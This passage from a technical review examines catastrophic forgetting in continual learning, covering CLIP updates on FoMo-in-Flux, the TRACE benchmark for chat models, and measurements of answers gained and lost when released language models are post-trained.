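| Plain fine-tuning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1,420 |
| Fine-tuning with weight averaging | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1,420 |
| LoRA (smallest version) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1,898 |
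| Normalisation layers only | 0.68 | 0.66 | 3,179 |
| Text encoder only | 0.43 | 0.26 | 12,982 |
| EWC | 99.00 | 1.01 | 14 |

These allowances affect how the results should be interpreted. Updating only the normalisation layers preserves zero-shot ability well but adds little knowledge, even with more than twice as many steps as plain fine-tuning, so the problem is how little those few weights can learn. EWC also retains zero-shot ability well and learns little, but it had only 14 steps per update, about 1 percent of the usual training. Its result mostly reflects that lack of training.

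Fourteen steps may not be a fair test of EWC. The method usually estimates once per task, not at every step, which weights matter, so the figure of 99 times the normal compute per step probably depends on the implementation. A version that needed less compute would get more training steps and might both learn and forget more.

Adjusting the compute budget for memory is also a choice. If the budget counted only operations, training only the text encoder would get about 3,300 steps per update, and the adjustment raises this to almost 13,000. Saving memory doesn't help someone whose hardware has memory to spare. The choice doesn't affect the conclusion here, because training both encoders gave a better balance of accumulation and retention even with a ninth as many steps.

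Weight averaging gave the best balance. It accumulated nearly as much new knowledge as plain fine-tuning and kept more zero-shot ability, with almost no extra computation. After each update, the method averages the newly trained weights with the running average from earlier updates, which counts for 85 to 95 percent of the result. The next update starts from this new average.

Results depend on the size of the compute budget as well as on whether every method gets the same one. When Roth and colleagues varied the budget from a quarter of the default to six times the default, plain fine-tuning soon stopped improving on the geometric mean of the two scores, because the extra learning reduced retention too much. Weight averaging kept improving by a roughly constant amount each time the budget doubled. A comparison at one budget can therefore understate or overstate the gap between methods at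 another.

In *How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?*, a follow-up on the same benchmark, Udandarao, Roth and colleagues (2024) tested whether averaging can replace sequential training. They trained a separate copy of the original CLIP for each update and merged the copies. The best merging formula reached a combined score of 54.6, against 59.1 for plain fine-tuning with replay. Adding replay to the separate copies raised their score to 58.2, and giving recent copies more weight brought it to 58.9. The running average did better than all of these, and it made little difference which of seven formulas computed it. Over 50 and 100 updates, several other strategies kept pace at first but dropped off near the end, so a short sequence would not have shown their main weakness.

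### Six ways to order the data

Most of the experiments in the previous section rearranged whole datasets. FoMo-in-Flux can also rearrange individual concepts, so that one update may contain a bird, a vegetable and a painter. Roth and colleagues built six orders:

| Order | How they built it |
|---|---|
| Easy to hard | A larger CLIP model computes its contrastive loss on 50 images of each concept, mixed with 50 random web images. Concepts with the lowest loss come first. |
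| Rare first | They count how often each class name occurs in C4, a large collection of web text. The least frequent names come first. |
| Similar together | Starting from one concept, they repeatedly move to the remaining concept whose name is closest in CLIP's text space. They try every starting point and keep the best chain. |
| By date | Datasets follow their year of release, with concepts shuffled within each year. |
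| By dataset | Whole datasets follow one another in random order. |
| Random | They shuffle all the concepts. |

The measures of "easy" and "rare" are both approximate. The loss comes from a larger model than the one being trained. The word counts come from text alone, although CLIP learned from captioned images. They also can't separate two meanings of one word, so a rare bird whose name is also an everyday word would count as frequent.

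### Where the paths end

The four orders that mix concepts from different datasets take different paths to similar final scores. Random order follows the most favourable path, while grouping similar concepts together makes the slowest progress relative to the amount of data. Rare-first order ends highest, with 55.2 accumulation and 65.6 retention, and easy-to-hard order ends lowest, with 53.8 and 64.3. Roth and colleagues conclude that order mainly affects the early versions of a model.

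In a separate experiment with the same model, 20 updates raised accumulation by about 9.0 points and lowered retention by about 3.2. The 1.4-point gap in accumulation between these endpoints is small beside that gain. The 1.3-point gap in retention is about two fifths of that loss, which is harder to dismiss for someone who cares mainly about keeping zero-shot ability. Other choices can matter more than order, though. Replacing the web images used for replay with a sample from another collection, DataComp-Small, raised retention by up to 2.4 points.

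Ordering whole datasets does more harm. Accumulation stays comparable, but retention falls to about 62.8, compared with 64.4 for the random order. If the 3.2-point loss above came from a random-order run, CLIP started at about 67.6, and the loss would be 2.0 points for rare-first, 3.3 for easy-to-hard and 4.8 for whole datasets. In the whole-dataset order, an update contains only about two datasets on average, so it pulls the model towards a narrow range of images. The paths for the date and dataset orders also swing more from one update to the next.

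Roth and colleagues then reversed the concept orders. Training from hard to easy ended with results similar to training from easy to hard, whereas some methods for text tasks forgot much less when hard tasks came first. Reversing the similarity order gave a steadier path, perhaps because the original order leaves poorly matched concepts for last, so the reversed order starts with a varied mixture.

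The exception was the order that put common concepts first and rare ones last. Accumulation ended clearly lower than with the other orders, and the model forgot many of the common concepts. The reverse order gave the best endpoint. This difference is hard to reconcile with a general rule that order affects only the path.

### Why the endpoints are close

Replay is the most likely reason that order has little effect on the final result. During the last update, the model trains on about 247,000 new examples and about 240,000 from the buffer, or about 12,600 from each of the 19 earlier updates if the sampling is even. So whatever the order, the model finishes by training on examples from nearly everything it has learned.

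When the buffer was removed and each batch was split evenly between new data and web images, accumulation was 14 points lower than with the standard mixture, and zero-shot retention was 2.5 points lower despite the larger share of web images. Since the usual gain in accumulation is only about 9 points, the model would have ended about 5 points worse than the original CLIP on the datasets it trained on.

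Replaying the web images matters less. When Roth and colleagues cut them to 5 percent of the mixture and split the rest about equally between new and buffered data, accumulation rose by 2.2 points and retention fell by only 0.3. The best balance came from a mixture of 10 percent new and 90 percent buffered data, with no web images.

Cho and colleagues found a drawback of larger replay buffers that these two averages could miss. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR100 in ten tasks and varied how many old examples the model could store. Larger buffers reduced forgetting, and simple replay beat more elaborate methods that needed much more processor time. But accuracy on each new task fell, because old data dominated the training and the model adapted less. Larger buffers also lengthened training in their experiments, whereas FoMo-in-Flux keeps training length constant, so the size of the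 effect may differ there. Reporting accuracy on the newest concepts after each update would show whether the mixture with 90 percent buffer has the same problem.

With replay, order also affects how often the model trains on each image. If the updates are equal in size and the buffer is sampled evenly, the model goes through the images from the first update about 15 times by the end, and those from the last update about three times. This could help to explain the frequency result, since rare-first order trains most on the concepts that CLIP probably handles worst, while the reverse order trains most on concepts it already handles well. Roth and colleagues instead attribute the result to the forgetting of common concepts at the end of the sequence. Sampling the buffer so that every concept gets the same total amount of training would help to separate the two explanations.

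Pretraining may also help explain why task order has little effect on the final result. In *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models without pretraining to predict the movements of road users on four kinds of road layout. They ran all 24 orders with four methods and three repeats, for a total of 288 runs. Order accounted for 65 to 91 percent of the variation in backward transfer and in error on the current task, and 90 to 99 percent of that effect came from which task was first. The smallest dataset was too small to learn from scratch, so orders that began with it performed badly. Changing the order of the later tasks made about as much difference as repeating the same run. CLIP is pretrained and never has to learn its first task from scratch, which removes the main source of order effects in that study.

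Pretraining doesn't guarantee similar final results across task orders, however. *Bisecle* (2025) reports results for LLaMA-Adapter, which adds small trainable parts to a pretrained language model, on eight video-question tasks in four orders. Final accuracy ranged from 52.65 to 57.68, and average forgetting from 5.55 to 12.85. The paper's own method beat this baseline by 9.6 points in one order and 0.3 in another.

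Roth and colleagues varied the order and the mixture separately, so their results don't show how much replay is needed for different orders to produce similar final results. Running the six FoMo-in-Flux orders without the buffer, or with buffers of several sizes, would test this. A hospital that must delete patient data after each update therefore can't assume that order won't matter for its final model.

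Two other gaps limit the conclusion about order. Roth and colleagues repeated only the random order, with three seeds. Those runs followed very similar paths, which suggests little noise, but they ran each of the other orders only once, and the dataset order is one of an enormous number of possible shuffles. They also compared endpoints only by averages, and in MLLM-CTBench averages hid large changes on individual tasks.

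The order experiments also don't test whether the ranking of methods is stable across orders. The main comparison uses the random order, which has the most favourable path. Weight averaging might rank higher or lower when updates contain whole datasets, since each update would then pull the weights in a more specialised direction.

### Larger models

Roth and colleagues repeated the 20 updates with larger versions of CLIP. The table shows the change from each model's own starting point.

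| Image encoder | Parameters in the whole model | Accumulation | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 150 million | +9.0 | −3.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 428 million | +9.4 | +0.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | 986 million | +10.1 | −1.5 |
| ViT-g/14 | 1,367 million | +9.8 | −0.05 |

All three larger models kept more zero-shot ability than ViT-B/16 and learned slightly more. Retention doesn't improve steadily with size, though, as the second-smallest model retained the most. Its positive score means that training raised its average on the control datasets, perhaps because the training data included related datasets.

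The paper's summary describes the benefit as holding "even within the same compute budget", but this experiment fixed the number of steps, not the compute. A step takes far more compute with a billion parameters than with 150 million. Under the benchmark's fixed compute budget, the larger models would have had fewer steps, which usually means less forgetting and less learning. The results support using a larger model if the compute budget can grow with it, but they don't establish which size is best for a fixed budget.

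Spare capacity is a plausible reason for the benefit. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) argues that learning need not cause forgetting if a model has room for the new information and the training includes a signal to preserve its old predictions. In a small experiment, replaying examples the model had generated itself eliminated forgetting. The paper also identifies the amount of data and the learning rates of both pretraining and fine-tuning as influences on forgetting, so size alone wouldn't be enough. For robot models, *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that strong pretraining with a small amount of replay may make more complex methods unnecessary.

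## Eight text tasks and the loss of general ability in chat models

CLIP has one basic skill, matching images to text, so a varied group of image datasets gives a reasonable picture of what it could do before a task sequence. A chat model's abilities are harder to sample because they include recalling facts, doing arithmetic, drafting emails and refusing to write hateful messages. The benchmark *TRACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measures damage to such abilities as well as forgetting within the sequence.

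The sequence has eight datasets with 5,000 training examples each, in this order:

| Dataset | Task | Expected answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-STANCE | Judge a Chinese social media post's position on a topic | One letter | Accuracy |
| FOMC | Judge whether a US central bank statement favours tighter or looser policy | One letter | Accuracy |
| MeetingBank | Summarise a city council meeting | Summary | ROUGE-L |
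| Py150 | Write the next line of a Python program | Line of code | Edit similarity |
| ScienceQA | Answer a school science question | Letter, then reasons | Accuracy |
| NumGLUE-cm | Solve an arithmetic word problem | Number | Accuracy |
| NumGLUE-ds | Solve an arithmetic word problem | Number | Accuracy |
| 20Minuten | Simplify a German news article | Simpler text | SARI |

ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference text the answer reproduces in the same order, and SARI measures the quality of simplifications. Averaging such different scores is awkward because some tasks influence the average far more than others. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 39.5 on 20Minuten with six examples in the prompt and 40.8 after training, while its FOMC accuracy rose from 48.3 to 73.5.

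### Control sets for a chat model

TRACE adds three metrics to final average accuracy and backward transfer. They share one formula. With G(i,k) for the score on control test k after task i, and M tests in the group,

Change after task i = [ (G(i,1) − G(0,1)) + … + (G(i,M) − G(0,M)) ] / M

This is control-set loss with the sign reversed, so negative values are losses. The groups of tests are:

- General ability: MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics), BBH (23 difficult reasoning tasks), TyDiQA (questions about passages in 11 languages), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and PIQA (physical common sense).
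- Instruction following: 175 everyday requests from the Self-Instruct collection and 300 from LIMA, a set drawn mostly from question-and-answer forums.
- Safety: 178 prompts from CoNa that ask for hateful speech.

These tests serve the same purpose as the zero-shot datasets used with CLIP, because they aren't part of the task sequence and the model is scored on them before the sequence starts. They aren't all zero-shot, though. The prompts for MMLU, GSM8K and BBH include five, eight and three solved examples, respectively.

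Instruction following and safety have no answer key, so instead of the formula, Wang and colleagues have GPT-4 compare the trained model's answer with the original model's. GPT-4 picks the more helpful answer for instruction following and the less harmful one for safety, or declares a tie. It compares each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time.

### What the 2023 models lost

Wang and colleagues trained five chat models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-chat and Vicuna and the 7-billion-parameter version of Baichuan2. All are long out of date, so the results are mainly useful for understanding the metrics.

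The best-known result is the drop in mathematics. The paper's summary reports that Llama-2-chat 13B fell from 28.8 percent to 2 percent on GSM8K. The results table gives the starting score as 43.14 percent, and the published average for general ability matches that higher figure. From either starting point, the model lost nearly all of its accuracy. All five models scored below 5 percent after plain fine-tuning of all their weights.

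But all five models improved on TyDiQA. Llama-2-chat 7B, for example, went from 23.47 to 33.23. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the Chinese and German tasks helped with other languages.

Instruction following got much worse. In the one comparison with published percentages, the fully fine-tuned model won against its original version on 12 percent of prompts, tied on 30 percent and lost on 58 percent. With replay, it won on 15 percent and lost on 55 percent. LoRA did worst of the three methods. The small improvement from replay may be overstated, because the replayed data included examples from LIMA, which also supplied most of the test prompts.

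Most safety comparisons ended in ties, and Wang and colleagues conclude that training on ordinary tasks leaves safety largely intact. That is a broad conclusion to draw from 178 prompts about one kind of harm, and a tie doesn't show that either answer was safe. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) study services where customers upload their own training data. They start instead from the observation that adapting a model to new tasks degrades safety, and they treat the loss as catastrophic forgetting.

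### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Which training method causes less forgetting depends on the metric and the model. In this table, "Full" means plain fine-tuning of all the weights, and every figure is a change in points.

| Model | Backward transfer, full | Backward transfer, LoRA | General ability, full | General ability, LoRA | GSM8K, full | GSM8K, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | −8.3 | −45.7 | −2.6 | −7.0 | −22.6 | −11.4 |
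| Llama-2 13B | −7.0 | −36.5 | −13.3 | −7.8 | −41.0 | −18.4 |
| Vicuna 7B | −8.4 | −23.7 | −2.8 | −5.3 | −19.8 | −4.8 |
| Vicuna 13B | −5.9 | −28.4 | −9.3 | −6.8 | −33.3 | −14.0 |
| Baichuan2 7B | −15.4 | −9.0 | −2.9 | −1.8 | −29.0 | −10.5 |

(For the two Vicuna models with LoRA, the paper gives general-ability changes of −5.13 and −6.18, but its six test scores average to −5.31 and −6.81.)

On the eight tasks, LoRA causes far more forgetting than full fine-tuning in four of the models, while in Baichuan2 full fine-tuning causes more. Wang and colleagues also conclude that full fine-tuning reduces general ability more than LoRA does. This is true for every model on GSM8K, but for only three on the average of the six tests. The 7B Llama model, which shows the largest gap in backward transfer, isn't one of those three.

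The two methods are closer on that model than the average suggests. Full fine-tuning lost 32.8 points in total on MMLU, GSM8K and BBH but gained 17.4 on the other three tests, which cancelled more than half of the loss. LoRA improved on none of the six tests and lost 17.1 points on BoolQ alone. Without BoolQ and TyDiQA, full fine-tuning would have the larger average loss, 8.1 points against 5.8. LoRA is the better choice here for keeping arithmetic ability, and full fine-tuning for learning the eight new tasks.

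These differences can't be attributed to LoRA itself, because the training schedules also differed. The LoRA runs used a learning rate ten times higher and made 40 passes over the datasets in total, compared with 28 for full fine-tuning.

### Right answers in the wrong format

FOMC, the second task, shows something odd. These are the fully fine-tuned models' accuracies on it at five points in the sequence:

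| Model | After FOMC | After Py150 | After ScienceQA | After NumGLUE-cm | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 73.5 | 65.8 | 0 | 59.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 75.4 | 74.8 | 3.0 | 72.1 | 71.7 |
| Vicuna 7B | 73.8 | 74.4 | 0 | 60.5 | 67.5 |
| Vicuna 13B | 74.1 | 73.1 | 0 | 75.4 | 71.4 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 68.1 | 31.8 | 2.0 | 36.3 | 33.5 |

FOMC has three possible answers, so a model guessing at random would be right about a third of the time. Training on a task made up of arithmetic problems restored most of the accuracy, even though those problems contain no information about central banks.

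The scoring rules may explain this. Under TRACE's official protocol, as described in *SAE-FD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model's whole output has to match the reference exactly for C-STANCE, FOMC and the two arithmetic tasks, while only the first letter counts for ScienceQA. ScienceQA answers consist of a letter followed by a paragraph of reasons, so a model that has just learned this style may answer a FOMC question with the correct letter, add an explanation, and score zero. The arithmetic problems, whose answers are bare numbers, then train it to give short answers again.

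If ScienceQA comes last, the model never gets that correction. Wang and colleagues ran one such order with the 7B Llama model. It ended with scores of zero on both FOMC and C-STANCE, and backward transfer was −22.1 instead of −8.3. The two zeros account for 83 percent of that forgetting.

Something similar probably inflates the forgetting measured for LoRA. After the German simplification task, the last in the usual order, the 7B Llama model with LoRA scored zero on ScienceQA and both arithmetic tasks, and 0.4 on Py150. One task earlier, it had scored 53.5, 23.5, 48.6 and 45.2 respectively. Stopping before the German task would have given a backward transfer of −24.5 instead of −45.7. Without the model's written answers, nobody can tell how many were correct but unreadable to the scorer. Still, the sudden drop to near zero on all four tasks looks more like a change in how the model responds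 than the loss of four separate skills.

The control tests are also affected. Two of the BBH tasks, "web of lies" and "navigate", ask yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would score about 50. Full fine-tuning took Llama-2-chat 13B from 92.4 to 4.4 on one and from 65.6 to 4.0 on the other. With replay, the model scored about 60 on both.

Format may have helped the TyDiQA results in the same way. Before training, the 13B Llama model matched the reference answer exactly on 0.7 percent of the Korean questions, although its answers shared a fair number of words with the references. After training, it matched 40.2 percent exactly. The task sequence contains no Korean, so the model may have just stopped answering in full sentences. Neither this change nor better multilingual ability would explain why English scores fell slightly.

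Changes in answer format can't explain all of the loss. For MMLU, BoolQ and PIQA, the evaluator compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything. The fully fine-tuned 7B Llama model lost almost nothing on these three tests, which suggests that most of its damage was in how it wrote answers. But Llama-2-chat 13B fell from 54.6 to 41.9 on MMLU, Vicuna 13B fell from 56.2 to 37.9, and LoRA had a large loss on BoolQ. In models for images and text, Guo and colleagues trace forgetting mainly to worse knowledge in the reasoning steps, not to a shift in the final choice.

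Later work supports separating the two kinds of loss. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's alignment with a task from its knowledge. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026), fine-tuned models largely stopped following an instruction to answer directly with A, B, C or D, while the correctness of their answers changed much less. When the mathematics training data labelled questions and answers differently from the test, the models kept more of their old behaviour under the usual labels and still did about as well on GSM8K.

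A more lenient scorer would accept a correct letter inside a longer answer, but it can introduce other errors. The scorer in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) searched the whole response and took the last option mentioned as the answer. A model that gave the right answer and then explained why the others were wrong therefore got no credit, and on one test this gave a fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points. The paper recommends scoring the requested answer line first and reporting how often that line is missing.

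Strict scoring is still useful when a company's software accepts only a single letter, because a correct letter inside a paragraph would be a failure. Reporting the strict score, the lenient score and the share of unreadable answers would show the company whether to retrain the model or just fix how its software reads the output.

### Training on written reasoning

A model's GSM8K score can fall even if its answers remain readable. The reference answers in TRACE's arithmetic tasks are numbers with no working, so models may learn to skip the working and give a wrong number. Wang and colleagues found that BBH scores rose after training on ScienceQA, whose answers include reasons, and fell after the other tasks.

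They tested the idea by adding reasoning to every training answer. People wrote three examples per task and GPT-4 wrote the rest, which had to agree with the known answers. In a manual check of 100, reviewers approved 94. The 7B Llama model then trained on 500 of these examples per task:

| Training data | Final average | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 examples per task, answers only | 23.0 | −19 |
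| 500 examples per task, with reasoning | 46.6 | −13.5 |
| 5,000 examples per task, answers only | 48.7 | −8.3 |

On GSM8K, the model with reasoning scored about 16 percent, 12.7 points higher than the one with answers only. The score was 26 percent before any training and 3.5 percent after ordinary full fine-tuning, so reasoning prevented a little over half of the loss. The model with reasoning also won 20 percent of the instruction-following comparisons, up from 12 percent.

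This is only a partial test of the explanation. The GSM8K comparison appears to use an answers-only model trained on 5,000 examples per task, and the model trained with reasoning had a tenth as much data, which could reduce the damage by itself. The reasoning also came from a much stronger model, and training on it may have taught the smaller model some mathematics. Training on the same 500 problems with and without the reasoning, then testing both models on GSM8K, would separate these effects.

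The experiment also accidentally tested the effect of format. Most of the prompts required reasoning before the answer, but the Python task required the answer first. Accuracy on FOMC fell from 47.6 to 0.2 after training on Python, then rose to 56.3 after training on ScienceQA, which again put reasoning first.

### TRACE in 2026

TRACE is still in use, but papers now run different versions of it. The original has 2,000 test examples per dataset. Zhang and colleagues use 500, as does *Sparse Subspace-to-Expert Sharing for Task-Agnostic Continual Learning* (2026). *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) keeps six of the eight tasks, with 3,000 training examples each, and scores all of them with ROUGE-L, which gives partial credit to a correct letter followed by an explanation, where exact match gives none. *The Parts Are Greater Than the Sum* (2026) changes the number of passes over the data and uses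 QLoRA, a version of LoRA that needs less memory. *CRAFT* (2026) also runs a longer version with seven classification tasks added at the end.

Results for the same baseline can differ widely between papers. For the 7B Llama model with plain LoRA, Wang and colleagues measured a final average of 12.7, while Zhang and colleagues list 34.3, with backward transfer of −18.5. Zhang and colleagues also score the German task with ROUGE-L instead of SARI, which gives about 22 where others get about 40 and lowers the eight-task average by roughly two points.

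Their own method, SAE-FD, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. During later training, it penalises changes to these features on 200 stored examples from each earlier task. On the 7B Llama model, SAE-FD reached a final average of 52.7 with backward transfer of −0.46. GORP, the best earlier method in their comparison, reached 50.4 with −0.70. Zhang and colleagues caution that the two results aren't directly comparable because GORP trained for only one pass per task.

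The difference in backward transfer is also tiny. SAE-FD's accuracy on NumGLUE-cm rose from 38.3 to 40.7 after later training, which counts as negative forgetting. Nearly all the scores published for this task in both papers are multiples of 1/81, so the test probably has only 81 questions, whatever its stated size. If so, the number of correct answers rose from 31 to 33. Without those two answers, SAE-FD's backward transfer would be about −0.80, worse than GORP's.

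Newer models still forget under plain fine-tuning. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained all the weights of three models and measured backward transfer of −13.9 for Qwen2.5-7B, −10.9 for Qwen3-8B and −17.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. Replaying 1 percent of the old data reduced the loss to between 3.4 and 5.4 points. On Qwen2.5, most of the benefit came from FOMC, where accuracy was 28.4 without replay and 69.9 with it. Since so few examples made this difference, the model may have mostly lost the answer format rather than the ability to do the task.

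The paper's own method replays the model's high-scoring answers to old questions instead of the reference answers. It reduced the loss further, to between 2.0 and 2.9 points. For the accuracy tasks, the method selects answers with the same exact-match rule that scores the final model, so it also trains the model to use the format that the rule accepts. But selecting answers by the model's confidence worked about as well, so the benefit doesn't depend on that rule.

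The accuracy figures in this paper need checking. On Llama-3.1, the reported final averages are 61.9 for the new method and 58.3 for ordinary replay, but the new method's eight task scores average only 59.3, which reduces its lead from 3.6 points to 0.9. On Qwen2.5, the lead falls from 2.9 points to 0.6. The gaps between the two Qwen models are also strangely regular. Qwen3 scores exactly 0.40 points higher than Qwen2.5 on five of the eight tasks with plain fine-tuning, and exactly 2.08 points higher on the same five with the new method. Independent training runs would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, so the Qwen3 results shouldn't count as a separate confirmation until someone has repeated them.

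Both *SAE-FD* and *On-Policy Replay* run TRACE only in its original order, so training on brief arithmetic answers always comes after ScienceQA. Neither paper reports the changes in general ability, instruction following or safety. A method could therefore rank first in either paper's results even if its model had lost nearly all its ability in school mathematics. All five replay models from 2023 had this loss, scoring between 3 and 8 percent on GSM8K, although their backward transfer was slightly positive.

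## Counting answers gained and lost in released language models

Researchers designed the task sequences in TRACE and the other benchmarks discussed so far. Companies that release language models also train them in stages, but with different data and aims. Post-training follows pretraining and teaches a model to follow instructions and often to reason at length before it answers. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) measured what such stages add and remove by comparing released models with the versions their developers had started from. They made almost 30 of these comparisons, most of them within the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, using tests from 12 public benchmarks with close to 100 parts. The paper first appeared in October 2025, and the latest version adds six sets of free-form mathematics problems.

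### Four outcomes for each question

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly both before and after training. It may have kept the same 70 answers, or it may have lost ten and gained ten others. Accuracy is 70 percent either way. Harmon and colleagues object to averages for this reason: knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They sort every question into one of four groups:

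| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | Retained | Forgotten |
| **Wrong before** | Gained | Never acquired |

With N questions, the two rates of change are

Forgetting = (number right before and wrong after) / N

Gain = (number wrong before and right after) / N

The paper calls the gain "backward transfer". That term usually means the gain minus the forgetting, which equals the change in accuracy.

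The rates of lost and gained answers can almost cancel out. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 256 medical questions and tested it on four unrelated tasks. The model lost 3.56 percent of the answers and gained 3.61 percent, so its accuracy rose by 0.05 points. *MUSCLE* (2024), a study of updates to the Llama, Vicuna and Phi models, found that updates that improved accuracy less changed more answers from right to wrong.

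Software engineers also worry that a new version of a program will break something that used to work. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the "negative flip rate" for model updates, which counts the same lost answers as forgetting does here. Papers again differ in the denominator. *Positive-Congruent Training* divides by all the questions, while *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by those the old model got right. In the example above, ten lost answers give a rate of 10 percent by the first definition and 14.3 percent by the second.

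### Correcting for lucky guesses

Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, so some changes are only luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the k options at random. A random pick is wrong k − 1 times out of k, so there should be one lucky answer for every k − 1 wrong ones. If a is the accuracy as a fraction,

Lucky share = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

Known share = a − lucky share = (ka − 1) / (k − 1)

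At 80 percent accuracy with four options, the model gets 20 percent of the questions wrong. If those errors come from random guessing, the model also guesses about 6.7 percent of the questions correctly, and it answers the other 73.3 percent correctly without guessing.

A lucky answer turns into apparent forgetting if the model misses the same question after training. The paper estimates how often this happens by multiplying the lucky share before training by the error rate after it:

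Chance losses = [ (1 − a before) / (k − 1) ] × (1 − a after)

Corrected forgetting = forgetting − chance losses, or zero if that is negative

The correction for gains works the same way and equals the correction for losses. Applying both therefore lowers the two rates but leaves the difference between them unchanged, unless one of them reaches zero.

In the paper's example, accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80 to 70 percent and the model loses 10 percent of the answers. By the formula, chance losses are 0.2/3 × 0.3 = 2 percent, which leaves 8 percent. The paper gives "about 6%" in both the October 2025 version and the latest one. This looks like an arithmetic slip in the illustration, and nothing suggests it affects the results.

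A more important problem is that the formula probably removes too little. It applies the average miss rate after training, 30 percent, to questions the model had guessed. But the model will often have to guess these questions again, and a guess among four options is wrong three times in four. If all the guessed questions stay unknown, chance losses are 0.2/3 × 3/4 = 5 percent, and only 5 percent of the answers count as forgotten.

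Suppose a model is tested twice with no training in between. It has 80 percent accuracy and guesses on 26.7 percent of the questions, choosing afresh each time. On those questions, its chance of being right in the first test and wrong in the second is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16, which amounts to 5 percent of all questions. The printed formula subtracts only 0.2/3 × 0.2 = 1.3 percent, so the model would seem to have forgotten 3.7 percent of the answers and gained another 3.7 percent. The error is smaller for real models because they repeat many of their guesses.

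### How much a model could forget or gain

Harmon and colleagues report a ceiling on forgetting, because a model can only forget what it knew. The ceiling is the share of questions whose answers the model knew before training, and it is useful for weak models. Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) used the same formula in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* for Janus-Pro-7B, a model that both generates images and answers questions about them. Its ceiling on MMLU was only 32.3 percent.

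*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) notes a second ceiling on forgetting. The right-to-wrong rate can't exceed the new model's error rate, since every forgotten answer is also an error. In the paper's example, this limits forgetting to 30 percent, far below the published ceiling of 73.3 percent. The gap can be larger for strong models. The reasoning model QwQ-32B had a known share of 92.2 percent in mathematics after training. If all the questions had four options, it missed about 6 percent of them, so its forgetting of 1.5 percent was around a quarter of the possible maximum. The same loss is only about 2 percent of the published ceiling of 64.4 percent.

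The published ceiling on gains is the share of answers the model knows after training, which doesn't measure how much the model could have improved. In the example, the ceiling would be 60 percent, but the model got only 20 percent of the answers wrong before training.

### Results by training stage

The table gives overall corrected rates, in percent, for about half of the pairings. These totals seem to leave out free-form mathematics, because they didn't change when the paper added it. Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low if it is below 10 percent, moderate from 10 to 20 percent, and high above 20 percent.

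| Training stage | Released model | Forgetting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| More pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-Instruct 32B | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| | Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.4 |
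| | QwQ-32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| | s1.1 32B | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, much data | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |
| | Intellect-2 32B | 1.3 | 1.4 |

After further pretraining on code, the 7B model lost slightly more answers than it gained, with losses spread across subjects. Pretraining on mathematics caused greater losses, especially in the humanities and social sciences, where the model lost 20.0 percent of the answers, compared with 7.0 percent for the coding model of the same size.

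Instruction tuning and reasoning training from a base model (one without instruction tuning) mostly produced larger gains than losses, with the greatest gains in mathematics and logic. QwQ-32B gained 22.5 percent on multiple-choice mathematics and 54.8 percent on free-form problems. Training an instruction-tuned model on a small set of reasoning examples changed little outside free-form mathematics. Training it on large sets had effects ranging from almost no change to the worst losses in the study.

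OpenMath2, which had those losses, may be in the wrong group. Its forgetting ceilings match those of the Llama 3.1 base model in all nine categories that the two tables share, so the comparison seems to start from the base model rather than the instruction-tuned one. Comparing models that came from different bases can lead to errors, as it did in an early draft of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*.

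The largest losses after instruction tuning were in the categories "Culture" (up to 25.3 percent, for Llama) and "Knowledge" (up to 23.4 percent, for Qwen2.5-Instruct 14B). Both category names are broader than the tests they cover. "Culture" consists of two tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations, and "Knowledge" has four parts, including counting objects and a reading-comprehension test. The science and liberal arts categories cover more than 40 subjects between them and are a better guide to factual knowledge. Forgetting in those categories was between 4.4 and 8.7 percent for the four sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct. Harmon and colleagues also grouped tests with similar patterns of forgetting, which tends to exaggerate the differences between categories.

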